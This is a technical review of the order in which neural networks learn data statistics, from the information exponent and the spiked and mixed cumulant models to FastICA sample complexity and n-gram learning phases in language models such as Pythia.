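The coefficients $b_k$ describe the data. A spike in the mean makes $b_1$ non-zero, so the information exponent is 1. If the mean is zero and the variance along the spike differs from 1, the exponent is 2. If the mean, variance and third cumulant all match those of the noise but the fourth cumulant differs, the exponent is 4. The coefficients $a_k$ describe the neuron, which can detect a statistic of order $k$ only if $a_k$ is non-zero.

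Ben Arous and colleagues obtained these costs for online SGD:

| Information exponent | Examples needed for weak recovery |
|---|---|
| 1 | about $d$ |
| 2 | between $d \log d$ and $d \log^2 d$ |
| 3 or more | about $d^{k-1}$, up to a factor of $\log^2 d$ |

Small changes to a problem can move it from one row to another. In one of their examples, a neuron is trained to match a teacher neuron on Gaussian inputs. The exponent is 1 for the activation function $s^3$, which equals $h_3(s) + 3h_1(s)$, and 3 for $s^3 - 3s$, which is $h_3(s)$ alone. In simulations with 3,000 inputs and 90 million examples, training with $s^3 - 3s$ used almost all its examples in the search phase. Runs that began with an overlap of 0.5 converged within 1.5 million examples. From such a start, a number of examples proportional to $d$ is enough whatever the exponent.

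### Why a fourth cumulant costs $d^3$ examples

The $d^3$ follows from two requirements on the learning rate. Write the step size as $\delta/d$. When $k = 4$ and the loss falls as $\alpha$ grows, one step of online SGD changes the overlap by approximately

$$\alpha_{t+1} - \alpha_t = \frac{\delta}{d}\,a\,\alpha_t^3 + \frac{\delta}{d}\,\xi_t,$$

where $a$ is a positive constant and $\xi_t$ is random noise of order 1, which arises because each step uses a single example. The power is 3 because the gradient is the derivative of $\alpha^4$.

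Without the noise, the overlap follows $d\alpha/dt = a\delta\alpha^3/d$, whose solution is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha_0^2} - \frac{1}{\alpha(t)^2} = \frac{2a\delta t}{d}.$$

The starting value $\alpha_0$ is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the overlap reaches a fixed size after roughly $T = d^2/\delta$ steps, ignoring constants. Three quarters of that time passes before the overlap doubles, so the error stays on a plateau and then drops comparatively fast.

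A large $\delta$ would shorten the wait, but it also amplifies the noise. After $T$ steps the noise terms have added up to a random walk of size $\delta\sqrt{T}/d$. To keep this below the starting overlap of $1/\sqrt{d}$, $\delta^2 T$ must be at most about $d$. Inserting $T = d^2/\delta$ gives $\delta \le 1/d$, and therefore

$$T = \frac{d^2}{\delta} \ge d^3.$$

Rescaling the weights leads to the same limit. The gradient for one example has length about $\sqrt{d}$ and is nearly perpendicular to the spike, so rescaling the weights to length 1 shrinks the overlap $\alpha$ by a fraction of about $\delta^2/(2d)$ per step. The pull towards the spike outweighs this loss only if $\delta$ is less than about $\alpha^2$, which is $1/d$ at the start.

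For any exponent $k \ge 3$, the same calculation gives $T = d^{k/2}/\delta$ and a largest safe $\delta$ of $d^{1-k/2}$, so $T = d^{k-1}$. For $k = 2$, the pull is proportional to the overlap, so the overlap grows exponentially and needs only about $(d/\delta)\log d$ steps. The largest safe $\delta$ is then about $1/\log d$, which gives $d \log^2 d$ steps.

### A spike that only higher cumulants reveal

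The cost of one training method is not necessarily the cost of the problem. Székely, Bardone and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently*, asked how many examples any method needs. In their spiked cumulant model, one class is standard Gaussian noise. An input from the other class is

$$x = S\left(\sqrt{\beta}\,\nu v + z\right),$$

where $z$ is Gaussian noise, $\nu$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and $\beta$ sets the strength of the spike. (They also allow other non-Gaussian distributions for $\nu$.) Without the matrix $S$, the variance along $v$ would be $1 + \beta$ and the spike would be visible in the covariance. $S$ divides the component along $v$ by $\sqrt{1+\beta}$ and leaves the other directions alone. This operation, called whitening, restores the variance to 1. What remains is a fourth cumulant of $-2\beta^2/(1+\beta)^2$ along the spike,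 or about −1.65 for $\beta = 10$, and further cumulants of higher even order.

With unlimited computing time, about $d$ examples are enough to tell the classes apart. Székely and colleagues proved that fewer are not enough, and in small dimensions, a search through every candidate spike began to succeed at around $d$ examples. In their setup, each of the spike's $d$ entries is plus or minus one before rescaling, so there are $2^d$ candidates, and the search soon takes too long as $d$ grows.

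Methods that run in time polynomial in $d$ appear to need $d^2$ examples. A rough count explains this number. Estimating each of the roughly $d^4$ fourth-order statistics from $n$ examples gives a squared error of order $1/n$. The sum of these squared errors fluctuates around its expected value by about $\sqrt{d^4}/n = d^2/n$. The spike adds the square of its fourth cumulant to the sum, so it stands out once $n$ is well above $d^2$. The same count for the $d^2$ entries of a covariance matrix gives a requirement of about $d$ examples.

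Simple methods succeed above $d^2$ samples, and an analysis of low-degree polynomials suggests that even cleverer methods fail below that. Székely and colleagues took the likelihood ratio of the two hypotheses, "all noise" and "spiked", and kept only the part that a polynomial of slowly growing degree can express. The norm of this part tends to 1, the value it would have with no spike, if $n$ grows more slowly than $d^2$, and diverges if $n$ grows faster.

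The calculation proves that polynomials of this degree cannot separate the two hypotheses well with fewer than about $d^2$ examples. Extending this result to every polynomial-time algorithm requires a conjecture by Hopkins, which has held up on many benchmark problems but has not been proved in general. The conjecture also applies only to problems that are sufficiently symmetric and robust to a little random noise. A method that detects a spike need not resemble SGD, so the limit does not show that a neural network can succeed with about $d^2$ examples.

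Székely and colleagues tested that by experiment. They compared two-layer networks to random features, a method that keeps the first-layer weights at their random initial values and trains only the second layer. Both had $5d$ hidden units. When the spike was in the covariance, the networks succeeded with a number of examples proportional to $d$, while random features needed a number proportional to $d^2$. When the spike was in the higher cumulants, the networks needed on the order of $d^2$ examples, and random features did no better than guessing with that many. Random features can fit only a quadratic function of the inputs at that sample size, but the fourth cumulant requires a polynomial of degree four.

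They found a similar gap on the sharp-edged images of Ingrosso and Goldt, using networks whose first-layer weights they could hold progressively closer to their starting values. With 20 inputs, the network whose first-layer weights changed least failed to distinguish these images from Gaussian ones after training on 20,000 examples. Networks that change their first-layer weights therefore have an advantage in learning higher-order statistics, at least in these tasks.

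The $d^2$ result is consistent with the $d^3$ result of Ben Arous and colleagues because the settings differ. Their theorem concerns one neuron that sees each example once, whereas Székely and colleagues trained wide networks on fixed training sets and stopped when test accuracy was best. Reusing examples may explain part of the difference, but the experiments did not isolate its effect.

### The same problem without labels

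Finding the spike in the spiked cumulant model is also the task of independent component analysis (ICA), a method from the 1990s that uses no labels. It whitens the data, then looks for the direction $w$ in which $w \cdot x$ is least Gaussian by maximising or minimising the average of a contrast function $G(w \cdot x)$. One example is $G(s) = s^4 - 3$, whose average over whitened data is the fourth cumulant of $w \cdot x$.

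On patches of photographs, ICA finds small striped edge detectors called Gabor filters, and convolutional networks develop similar filters in their first layer. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, tracked three such networks as they trained on ImageNet. The fourth cumulant of the first-layer pre-activations stayed near zero at first, then rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. They also inspected the filters of one of the networks, AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and found that its Gabor filters formed during the same period. This makes ICA a reasonable simplified model of how the first layer learns, although the networks learned from labels and ICA does not use them.

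The most widely used ICA algorithm, FastICA, updates the weights by

$$\tilde{w} = \mathbb{E}[x\,G'(w \cdot x)] - \mathbb{E}[G''(w \cdot x)]\,w$$

and then rescales them to length 1. For Gaussian data the two terms cancel exactly. For the spiked cumulant model with $G(s) = s^4 - 3$, the first term is $4(3w + \kappa_4\alpha^3 v)$ and the second is $12w$, so the difference is $4\kappa_4\alpha^3 v$. This vector is tiny at the start but points exactly along the spike. With infinite data, FastICA would therefore find the spike in one step, up to its sign.

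With finite data, the cancellation is only approximate. An average over $n$ examples has an error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in each of its $d$ components, so the total error has length about $\sqrt{d/n}$. The signal has length about $\alpha^3 = d^{-3/2}$, which exceeds the error only if $n$ is above $d^4$. Ricci and colleagues proved this threshold for a general class of contrast functions. Between $d^3$ and $d^4$ examples, one step improves the overlap but leaves it small in high dimensions. With fewer than $d^3$, the overlap is no better than at a random start.

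Plain online SGD needs fewer examples, about $d^3$ by the theorem of Ben Arous and colleagues, because it can find the spike over many steps instead of one. Ricci and colleagues reduced this to $d^2$ by smoothing the loss, a technique that others had developed for supervised learning. Smoothing replaces the contrast at $w$ with its average over directions at some distance from $w$, which provides a signal from outside the flat region where training starts.

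The gain depends on the contrast function. Let $k_2$ be the lowest non-constant order in its own Hermite expansion. With the best amount of smoothing, the cost is about

$$d^{\,3 - (k_2 - 2)/2}.$$

Smoothing does not reduce the number of samples needed for the contrast functions that practitioners prefer, because these have $k_2 = 2$. The fourth-order contrast $h_4$ has $k_2 = 4$, which gives a sample complexity of $d^2$, but choosing it requires knowing that the fourth cumulant is the informative one.

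| Method for the spiked cumulant model | Examples needed | For $d = 128$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | $d$ | 128 |
| Efficient tests, if the low-degree conjecture holds | $d^2$ | 16,384 |
| Online SGD on a smoothed fourth-order contrast | $d^2$ | 16,384 |
| Plain online SGD | $d^3$ | 2.1 million |
| FastICA, one step | $d^4$ | 268 million |

(The numbers leave out constants and logarithms.)

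FastICA did much better on photographs than the last row suggests. With $2d$ patches from ImageNet it made no progress, but with $2d^2$ patches it found a non-Gaussian direction from the start. Ricci and colleagues tested some possible reasons. Photographs have nonzero third cumulants, but FastICA cannot detect them because its contrast functions are symmetric. Heavy-tailed latent variables, which are common in models of images, did not change the scaling in simulations, though they increased the fluctuations between runs. Photographs may instead be more non-Gaussian than the model. The ratio of the fourth moment along learned Gabor filters to that along random directions tended towards a value above 2, which is the ratio for a spiked model with a heavy-tailed latent variable. But the estimate was still changing with patch size, so the evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best.

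### The missing plateau

The same puzzle appears in supervised training. Bardone and Goldt trained a two-layer network with 512 hidden units on their synthetic task, and its test error stayed on a long plateau before the network learned the higher-order signal. When they trained the same network on CIFAR-10, it moved quickly from Gaussian to non-Gaussian structure, with no visible plateau.

Convolution cannot be the whole explanation, because this network was fully connected. It does make the search much smaller, since a filter with 27 inputs gives $27^3$, or only about 20,000. A smooth curve could also be the sum of many small steps at different times, because photographs presumably contain many informative directions, while the synthetic task has three. Bardone and Goldt explored another possibility, that the pairwise and higher-order signals in photographs are related.

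Their mixed cumulant model can represent such a relation. Inputs in one class are standard Gaussian noise. In the other class,

$$x = \beta_m m + \sqrt{\beta_u}\,\lambda u + S\left(\sqrt{\beta_v}\,\nu v + z\right),$$

where $m$, $u$ and $v$ are fixed unit vectors and the three strengths are $\beta_m$, $\beta_u$ and $\beta_v$.

- The term $\beta_m m$ is the same for every example and shifts the mean.
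- In the second term, $\lambda$ is a standard Gaussian number, drawn anew for each example. It raises the variance along $u$ to $1 + \beta_u$ and adds no higher cumulants.
- The last term is the spiked cumulant model, with the spike $v$ hidden from the covariance.

The latent variables $\lambda$ and $\nu$ set the strength and sign of each spike in an example. In the first version of the task, they are independent. In the second, $\nu$ is the sign of $\lambda$, so whenever $u$ appears with a positive sign, $v$ does too. This gives the two variables a correlation of $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8. With this one change, the plateaus disappeared and the test loss fell smoothly, as it had on CIFAR-10.

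### How correlated latent variables shorten the search

For a single neuron, Bardone and Goldt explained the change with two equations. They left out the mean and took $u$ and $v$ to be at right angles. Let $\alpha_u = w \cdot u$ and $\alpha_v = w \cdot v$ be the overlaps with the two spikes. While both are small, the average loss is a constant minus

$$A\,\alpha_u^2 + B\,\alpha_u\alpha_v + C\,\alpha_v^4,$$

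where $A$ and $C$ are positive constants and $B$ is proportional to the average of $\lambda\nu$. Ignoring the noise of SGD, the overlaps follow

$$\frac{d\alpha_u}{dt} = 2A\,\alpha_u + B\,\alpha_v,$$

$$\frac{d\alpha_v}{dt} = B\,\alpha_u + 4C\,\alpha_v^3 - 2A\,\alpha_u^2\,\alpha_v.$$

The last term comes from the fixed length of the weights. As the neuron turns towards $u$, its overlap with every direction at right angles to $u$ shrinks.

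If the latent variables are independent, $B = 0$. The overlap with $u$ grows exponentially, but the only term that increases the overlap with $v$ is cubic, and the shrinking term may cancel it. Finding $v$ is then at least as hard as in the spiked cumulant model.

If $\lambda$ and $\nu$ are positively correlated, the second equation gains the linear term $B\alpha_u$. A neuron with a small positive overlap with $u$ tends to respond more strongly when $\lambda$ is positive. In those examples $\nu$ is usually positive too, so the average update has a component along $v$. With $d = 128$, both overlaps start near 0.09, and the linear term is about 128 times larger than the cubic one, ignoring coefficients. In high dimensions, even a weak correlation is therefore enough to make the overlap with $v$ grow at the same pace as the overlap with $u$, as long as the correlation does not shrink as $d$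 grows.

Bardone and Goldt proved that with correlated latent variables, about $d \log^2 d$ examples are enough for weak recovery of both spikes.

| Latent variables | Examples for one neuron to find $v$ | For $d = 128$ | Steps before the two-layer network used higher cumulants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | about $d^3$ | 2.1 million | about $10^6$ |
| Correlated | about $d \log^2 d$ | 3,000 | about $10^4$ |

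The simulations also used $d = 128$, with one example per step, so the last two columns are in the same units. In both columns the independent case needs more examples, by a factor of about 700 in theory and about 100 in simulation. The paper's text gives $10^6$ steps for the independent case in one place and $10^7$ in another, and the larger figure would raise the simulated ratio to 1,000. A close match would be a coincidence in any case, because the formulas omit constants and describe one neuron.

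The two formulas also assume different step sizes. The proof that independent latent variables require $d^3$ examples covers values of $\delta$ well below $1/d$, while $d \log^2 d$ requires a much larger $\delta$ of about $1/\log d$. At that larger value, the proof for independent latent variables applies only up to about $d \log^2 d$ steps, after which the SGD noise is too large. With $\delta = 1/(d \log d)$ in both cases, the comparison is between $d^3$ and $d^2 \log^2 d$. For $d = 128$, these are 2.1 million and about 390,000 examples, a much smaller difference, though it grows with $d$.

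### Is the fast learning still higher-order?

The correlation has a side effect on the covariance of the spiked class, which becomes

$$I + \beta_u\,uu^T + \sqrt{\frac{\beta_u\beta_v}{1 + \beta_v}}\;\mathbb{E}[\lambda\nu]\,\left(uv^T + vu^T\right),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. With the strengths from the simulations, $\beta_u = 5$ and $\beta_v = 10$, the direction of largest variance has an overlap of about 0.96 with $u$ and 0.29 with $v$. A method that uses only pairwise statistics could therefore recover part of $v$. This raises the objection that the network might be learning the covariance and nothing else.

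Bardone and Goldt tested this by evaluating their trained networks on Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance. With correlated latent variables, the loss on these inputs separated from the loss on the full data after about $10^4$ steps, so by then the networks were using higher cumulants. The covariance probably first gives some neurons an overlap with $v$ that no longer shrinks with $d$, and the cubic pull is then strong enough to act on them.

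Bardone and Goldt report that making the spikes themselves overlap, so that $u \cdot v = \rho > 0$, does not speed up learning of the non-Gaussian part if $\lambda$ and $\nu$ are independent. The cross term in the covariance contains the average of $\lambda\nu$, which is zero for independent variables, so the covariance is $I + \beta_u uu^T$ whatever the angle between the spikes. The pairwise pull is therefore only towards $u$. It gives the neuron the part of $v$ that lies along $u$, which it would have learned anyway, but no linear pull towards the rest of $v$.

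This argument fully covers only the search phase. Once the neuron has learned $u$, its overlap with $v$ is about $\rho$, and the cubic pull towards the rest of $v$ no longer shrinks with $d$. This pull is proportional to $\rho^3$, which is 0.027 for $\rho = 0.3$, so it may be too weak to help noticeably. The derivation assumes orthogonal spikes and does not determine how much a large $\rho$ would help later in training.

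### Staircases in the target function

A related shortcut was already known for functions of structureless inputs. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, studied targets whose inputs are independent coins with values $\pm 1$. Any such target is a sum of products of inputs. It has the staircase property if the network can reach each long product by way of shorter ones. The function

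$$x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$$

has this property, since each product adds one input to the previous one. The single product $x_1x_2x_3$ lacks it and gives the network no lower step to start from. Abbe and colleagues proved that a layer-by-layer training method learns staircase functions in polynomial time on a certain class of networks, and found in experiments that ResNets trained with ordinary SGD can learn them too.

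Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, used a quantity called the leap to measure how far a function departs from a perfect staircase. For coin inputs, the leap is the largest number of new inputs the network must add at once when it learns the products in the best order. The leap is 1 for the staircase above and 3 for the single product. They conjectured that training time grows as $d^{\max(\text{leap},\,2)}$, up to logarithmic factors, and proved a version of this for two-layer networks learning some functions of Gaussian inputs. Each step updates at least $d$ numbers, so the training time of $d^4$ for a leap of 4 corresponds to about $d^3$ steps, which matches the number of steps for an information exponent of 4.

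The correlation between latent variables plays the role of a stair. Bardone and Goldt showed this with Gaussian inputs and the target

$$h_1(m \cdot x) + h_2(u \cdot x) + h_4(v \cdot x).$$

A two-layer network learned the three directions one after another, as in the mixed cumulant model with independent latent variables. The network found $v$ sooner when the product $(u \cdot x)(v \cdot x)$ was added to the target, or when the target was unchanged but the inputs' components along $u$ and $v$ were correlated.

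In the staircase theory, the structure is in the function that produces the labels, whereas in the mixed cumulant model it is in the inputs, and the label only records which class an input came from. The mixed cumulant model seems more natural for photographs, because the classes differ in how their pixels vary together and the labels are not computed from a polynomial.

### From one neuron to photographs

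The proofs for the mixed cumulant model cover a single neuron trained on the correlation loss, $1 - y\,\sigma(w \cdot x)$, which is simpler than the losses in common use. They also require the initial overlaps with $u$ and $v$ to have the same sign, which happens in half of random starts. With opposite signs, the linear terms push both overlaps towards zero and slow the search. A wide network probably avoids this because some of its neurons start with matching signs, and Bardone and Goldt did not see this slowdown in their simulations. The proofs cover only weak recovery, so they do not describe how the neuron combines the two spikes afterwards. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) extends the approach to networks that remove noise from images, using a "diffusion information exponent" in place of the original information exponent.

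A larger gap is that Bardone and Goldt assumed the correlation between latent variables and chose its strength, rather than measuring it in CIFAR-10 or any other set of photographs. They also left open how it would arise in real data. A smooth learning curve is consistent with correlated latent variables but does not show that they caused it.

The ImageNet experiment of Ricci and colleagues suggests that correlated latent variables cannot be the only cause of fast learning. FastICA whitens its inputs, which removes every cross term from the covariance and with it the linear pull towards $v$. Yet FastICA still found a non-Gaussian direction in photographs with far fewer examples than the spiked cumulant model requires. Some of the speed must therefore come from the higher cumulants themselves, which may be large along many directions in photographs. Measuring how the strength of an image's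 edges varies with its dominant pairwise patterns would show how much of the remaining speed correlated latent variables could explain.

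## Language models: from word frequencies to many-word interactions, 2024 to 2026

Belrose and colleagues extended research on the distributional simplicity bias from images to text. Because words have no average value, the frequencies of short word combinations can be used in place of moments. Language models learn these frequencies in roughly the expected order, first for single words, then for pairs of neighbouring words, then for longer combinations.

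A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. In next-token prediction, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In masked-word prediction, the model predicts a hidden token from the text on both sides. In both cases, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. Most of the models below are transformers, networks whose attention layers combine information from different positions in the text.

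An n-gram is a run of $n$ tokens. A single token is a unigram and a pair is a bigram. The simplest language models use only n-gram counts. A bigram model, for example, predicts the next token from only the current one.

### Why n-gram frequencies are moments

A network needs numbers as input, so it represents each token by a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the place of that token and 0 everywhere else. A text of $N$ tokens becomes $N$ such vectors in a row. Take a vocabulary of two words, "apple" and "pear", and texts of two tokens:

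| Text | Probability | Encoding $(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4)$ |
|---|---|---|
| apple apple | 0.4 | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| apple pear | 0.1 | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| pear apple | 0.2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| pear pear | 0.3 | (0, 1, 0, 1) |

The variable $x_1$ is 1 when the first token is "apple", so its mean, $\mathbb{E}[x_1] = 0.5$, is the probability of that event. The mean $\mathbb{E}[x_3] = 0.6$ is the probability that the second token is "apple". The product $x_1 x_3$ is 1 only when both tokens are "apple", so $\mathbb{E}[x_1 x_3] = 0.4$ is the frequency of the bigram "apple apple". The covariance is $0.4 - 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.1$, so "apple" follows "apple" more often than it would if the tokens were independent.

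Belrose and colleagues proved that, for any vocabulary and text of any length, every moment of the encoded text is an n-gram frequency and every n-gram frequency is a moment. Repeating a variable in a moment doesn't change its value, because each variable is 0 or 1 and so equals its own square. For example, $\mathbb{E}[x_1^2 x_3]$ is a third-order moment but still a bigram frequency. In general, a moment of order $k$ involves at most $k$ different tokens.

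Language models then multiply each one-hot vector by a matrix to get a shorter list of numbers, the token's embedding. Belrose and colleagues prove in a second theorem that, because this step is linear, two collections of text with the same n-gram frequencies up to order $k$ also have the same embedding moments up to order $k$.

The theorems define an n-gram more broadly than usual. Its tokens may have gaps between them, as in the skip-gram "the" followed two places later by "dog", and its frequency is specific to the tokens' positions in the text. Belrose and colleagues left skip-grams out of their experiments because of the memory and storage required. They also assumed that frequencies do not depend on position, which is reasonable for training text cut from longer documents.

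### Pythia on text without meaning

The experiments used Pythia, a family of transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, which the research group EleutherAI trained on a large text collection called the Pile. EleutherAI published saved copies of the models, called checkpoints, from many points in training. As with images, Belrose and colleagues generated data that match chosen low-order statistics and are otherwise as unpredictable as possible. They drew each token of unigram text independently, according to its frequency in the Pile, and each token of bigram text according to how often it follows the previous token there. They generated sequences of 2,049 tokens and measured each checkpoint's loss on them.

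The loss on both kinds of text first fell steeply to a minimum between steps 64 and 256, within the first 0.2% of Pythia's 143,000 training steps. It then rose until about step 1,024 and fell again. The loss on unigram text reached its minimum earlier than the loss on bigram text, as the distributional simplicity bias predicts. The minimum for unigram text was also higher, but this is weak evidence about learning, because unigram text is harder to predict. Even a perfect predictor has an average loss of 2.89 bits per byte on unigram text, compared with 2.04 on bigram text.

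The random seed made little difference to the curves. Belrose and colleagues also retrained the models with 14 and 70 million parameters using a much longer warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises, but this had no consistent effect on the curves' overall shape.

The fall and rise resemble the results for image classifiers on artificial images, but the second fall has no counterpart there.

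### Does in-context learning cause the second fall?

Belrose and colleagues suggest that the loss falls again because the models acquire in-context learning, the ability to use earlier parts of a text to improve their predictions. A model that has learned to predict meaningful sentences will at first predict bigram text badly. But over 2,049 tokens, it could learn which tokens tend to follow which, and that the wider context doesn't help.

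If so, the loss should decrease along the sequence, but only at checkpoints after the ability has formed. Belrose and colleagues found this pattern in the largest Pythia model. Early in training, its loss was about the same at every position. On bigram text, the loss began to decrease along the sequence after step 1,000, about when the second fall begins. On unigram text, it already decreased somewhat along the sequence at step 1,000, and it decreased more at the end of training.

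This evidence is correlational, as Belrose and colleagues acknowledge, and other things change at around the same time. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) examines the output layer, which turns a model's internal state into token probabilities. In three Pythia models, this layer reorganised most between steps 512 and about 1,600. The warm-up also ended in this period, at step 1,430, but results from the retrained models suggest it is unlikely to have caused the second fall.

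A stronger test would be to disable the mechanism behind in-context learning and check whether the second fall disappears. The obvious candidates are induction heads, parts of attention layers that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Olsson and others that found these heads form abruptly early in training. Induction heads would be useful on bigram text because whatever followed a token once is likely to follow it again.

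In the smaller models, the loss on the artificial text eventually rose again. Belrose and colleagues speculate that all the models learn n-gram statistics early, that features learned later displace them, and that larger models have more room to keep both. Later research has tested parts of this idea on other models and on Pythia's internals.

### The same order in other models

Artificial text is unlike anything in the training data, so a model's loss on it may be a poor guide to how the model predicts ordinary sentences. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, avoided this problem by using natural text. For words in web sentences absent from the training data, they compared the log-probability each model gave with the log-probability from n-gram counts, for $n$ from 1 to 5.

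The 1,418 checkpoints included some from Pythia, from versions of the older transformer GPT-2, and from models of two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV, which process text without standard attention. In all of these models, the correlation with unigram probabilities peaked first, followed by the correlations with bigrams, trigrams and so on up to 5-grams. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, and it fell further in larger models.

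Common words tend to occur in common phrases, so n-gram probabilities of different orders are correlated. To separate their effects, Michaelov and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted each model's log-probabilities from unigram probability, 5-gram probability and the similarity in meaning between a word and its context. During training, the weight on unigram probability rose first, while the weight on 5-gram probability stayed near zero or dipped slightly below it. The unigram weight then fell and the 5-gram weight rose, before both began to level off.

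At the unigram peak, the three quantities explained between 86% and 98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities. The share later fell but stayed at 50% or more, even in the largest models. Unigram probability also kept a positive weight of its own, so the models continued to give common words more probability than the 5-gram counts would justify.

On natural text, the models moved away from unigram prediction and did not return to it. This supports the in-context explanation of the second fall, because if the models had just gone back to n-gram prediction, they should have done so on natural text too.

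The amount of training text does not fully determine which stage a model has reached. The models trained on the OpenWebText collection generally reached each stage in fewer steps than Pythia, even though they used about 0.5 million tokens per step and Pythia used about 2 million. The solvable models of online learning cannot explain this difference, because they do not distinguish steps from examples.

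*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares training on randomly ordered text with three other orderings, including one by word frequency. Models went through the same phases under all four orderings, but the time they spent in each phase differed. The paper identified these phases by fitting a statistical model to the training runs, not by using n-gram tests, so the result is only indirect evidence about the order in which models learn statistics.

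### A bigram predictor inside the trained model

When a model's predictions move away from bigram probabilities, it may have discarded its bigram knowledge or built on it. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for that knowledge inside trained transformers with up to about 1 billion parameters. They kept the parameters fixed and trained a mask that sets most of them to zero, optimizing for a remaining network that has few parameters and predicts like a bigram model. The mask did not apply to the embeddings or output layer.

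They compared the subnetworks with bigram counts using surprisal, the negative log-probability of a token. In every model, they found a subnetwork whose surprisals correlated above 0.95 with those of the bigram model. About 10 million parameters were enough for nearly the best result, whatever the size of the full model. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the parameters outside the embeddings reached a correlation of 0.959, compared with 0.632 for the full model.

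The subnetworks in this model matched bigram counts best at around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions were closest to those counts. The model seems to have kept learning bigram statistics after they stopped dominating its output. The bigram information later became less compact, as a subnetwork with 500,000 parameters could reach a correlation of 0.949 at step 4,000 but only 0.919 at the end of training.

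A search over millions of parameters might find a bigram predictor that the model never uses. Chang and Bergen found one even in randomly initialised networks, although the match was worse. To test whether the trained models used the subnetwork, they removed it from each one. The loss rose sharply, and the model produced text that repeated a single common token. Removing a random set of parameters with the same size and distribution across layers had almost no effect.

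The removed parameters clearly matter, but they may be used for more than bigram prediction, so the experiment does not measure how much the model depends on bigram statistics specifically. It is evidence against the idea that later features erase the early ones. The tests on altered images left open whether trained classifiers still use means and covariances, but in transformers of this size, the corresponding low-order information survives to the end of training.

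### Factored attention and the order of interactions

N-gram models become impractical as $n$ grows, since a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows $10^{12}$ trigrams. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) replaced the counts with networks that limit how many tokens can interact at once.

A two-body distribution over texts $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$ has the form

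$$p(s) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, U(s_i, s_j)\right),$$

where $J_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between positions $i$ and $j$, and $U$ scores each pair of tokens. The exponent contains no term that depends on three tokens at once. The three coins with $x_3 = x_1 x_2$ cannot come from such a distribution, because every pair of them is independent. They need a three-body term.

In ordinary attention, the weight that connects two positions depends on the text. Factored attention fixes these weights after training, so they depend only on the positions. Its output at position $i$ is

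$$y_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, V x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the one-hot vector at position $j$, and $A$ and $V$ are matrices of trained weights. When the token at position $i$ is masked, each entry of $y_i$ is the score of one candidate token. The score is a sum of contributions from single tokens elsewhere in the text, which is exactly the form that a two-body distribution requires. One layer of factored attention can therefore learn two-body interactions and nothing beyond them.

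Deeper networks raise the limit by squaring the values between layers. With two layers, the scores contain products of two tokens from the context. Together with the masked token, that makes three. Each further layer adds another squaring and doubles the number of context tokens in a product, so $n$ layers can represent interactions up to order

$$2^{n-1} + 1.$$

This gives maximum orders of 2, 3, 5 and 9 for one to four layers, and 33 for six. An appendix gives $n + 1$ instead, but the degree of the polynomial and the orders Rende and colleagues report in their experiments agree with the formula above. Skip connections, like the shortcuts in ResNet18, keep the lower orders available. The formula is an upper limit, and a four-layer network can express some nine-body interactions but far from all of them.

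### Plateaus in a four-body task

Rende and colleagues studied the order of learning on data whose distribution they knew. They generated sequences of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of ten, using a distribution with only four-body terms in its exponent. They then trained factored networks with one, two and three layers on 25,600 sequences, hiding one token at a time. They also computed the lowest loss a model could reach with two-body, three-body or four-body interactions.

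The loss ended at the two-body limit for the one-layer network, the three-body limit for the two-layer network and the four-body limit for the three-layer network. The three-layer network's loss first plateaued at the two-body limit, then at the three-body limit. These plateaus can be matched to orders of interaction because their heights were known in advance, unlike the plateau that Saad and Solla found, which came from symmetry among hidden units.

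The layers also began to change in order, from last to first. During the two-body plateau, only the last layer had moved far from its initial weights. The middle layer followed, and the first layer changed near the end of training.

A simplified version of the two-layer network shows why. Replace the tokens by real numbers with mean zero and let the network predict $x_0$ from $x_1, \dots, x_L$. Write $a_j$ for the weights of the last layer and $B_{jk}$ for those of the first. The prediction is

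$$\hat{x}_0 = \sum_j a_j\,(x_j + \lambda_j^2), \qquad \lambda_j = \sum_k B_{jk}\, x_k,$$

where $x_j$ comes through the skip connection and $\lambda_j^2$ through the first layer. With $r = x_0 - \hat{x}_0$ for the remaining error, gradient flow on the squared error gives

$$\frac{da_j}{dt} = \mathbb{E}[r\,(x_j + \lambda_j^2)], \qquad \frac{dB_{kl}}{dt} = 2a_k\,\mathbb{E}[r\,\lambda_k x_l].$$

If the first layer starts at zero, every $\lambda_k$ is zero and the first layer cannot move. The last layer can, and its equation becomes

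$$\frac{da_j}{dt} = \mathbb{E}[x_0 x_j] - \sum_k \mathbb{E}[x_j x_k]\, a_k.$$

Only pairwise statistics appear, and the weights converge to values that give the best linear prediction of $x_0$. For Gaussian data, no better prediction exists, and Rende and colleagues show that the first layer does not improve it.

Now let the first layer start with small weights instead. As long as they remain small,

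$$\frac{dB_{kl}}{dt} \approx 2a_k \sum_m B_{km}\,\mathbb{E}[r\, x_m x_l].$$

Rende and colleagues worked this out for a diagonal $B$. The averages on the right are combinations of third cumulants, so the first layer responds to exactly the statistics that the last layer cannot use. Whether the first layer's weights grow depends on the signs of these cumulants and of $a_k$. If they do, they grow at a rate proportional to their size, which produces a plateau, as in deep linear networks.

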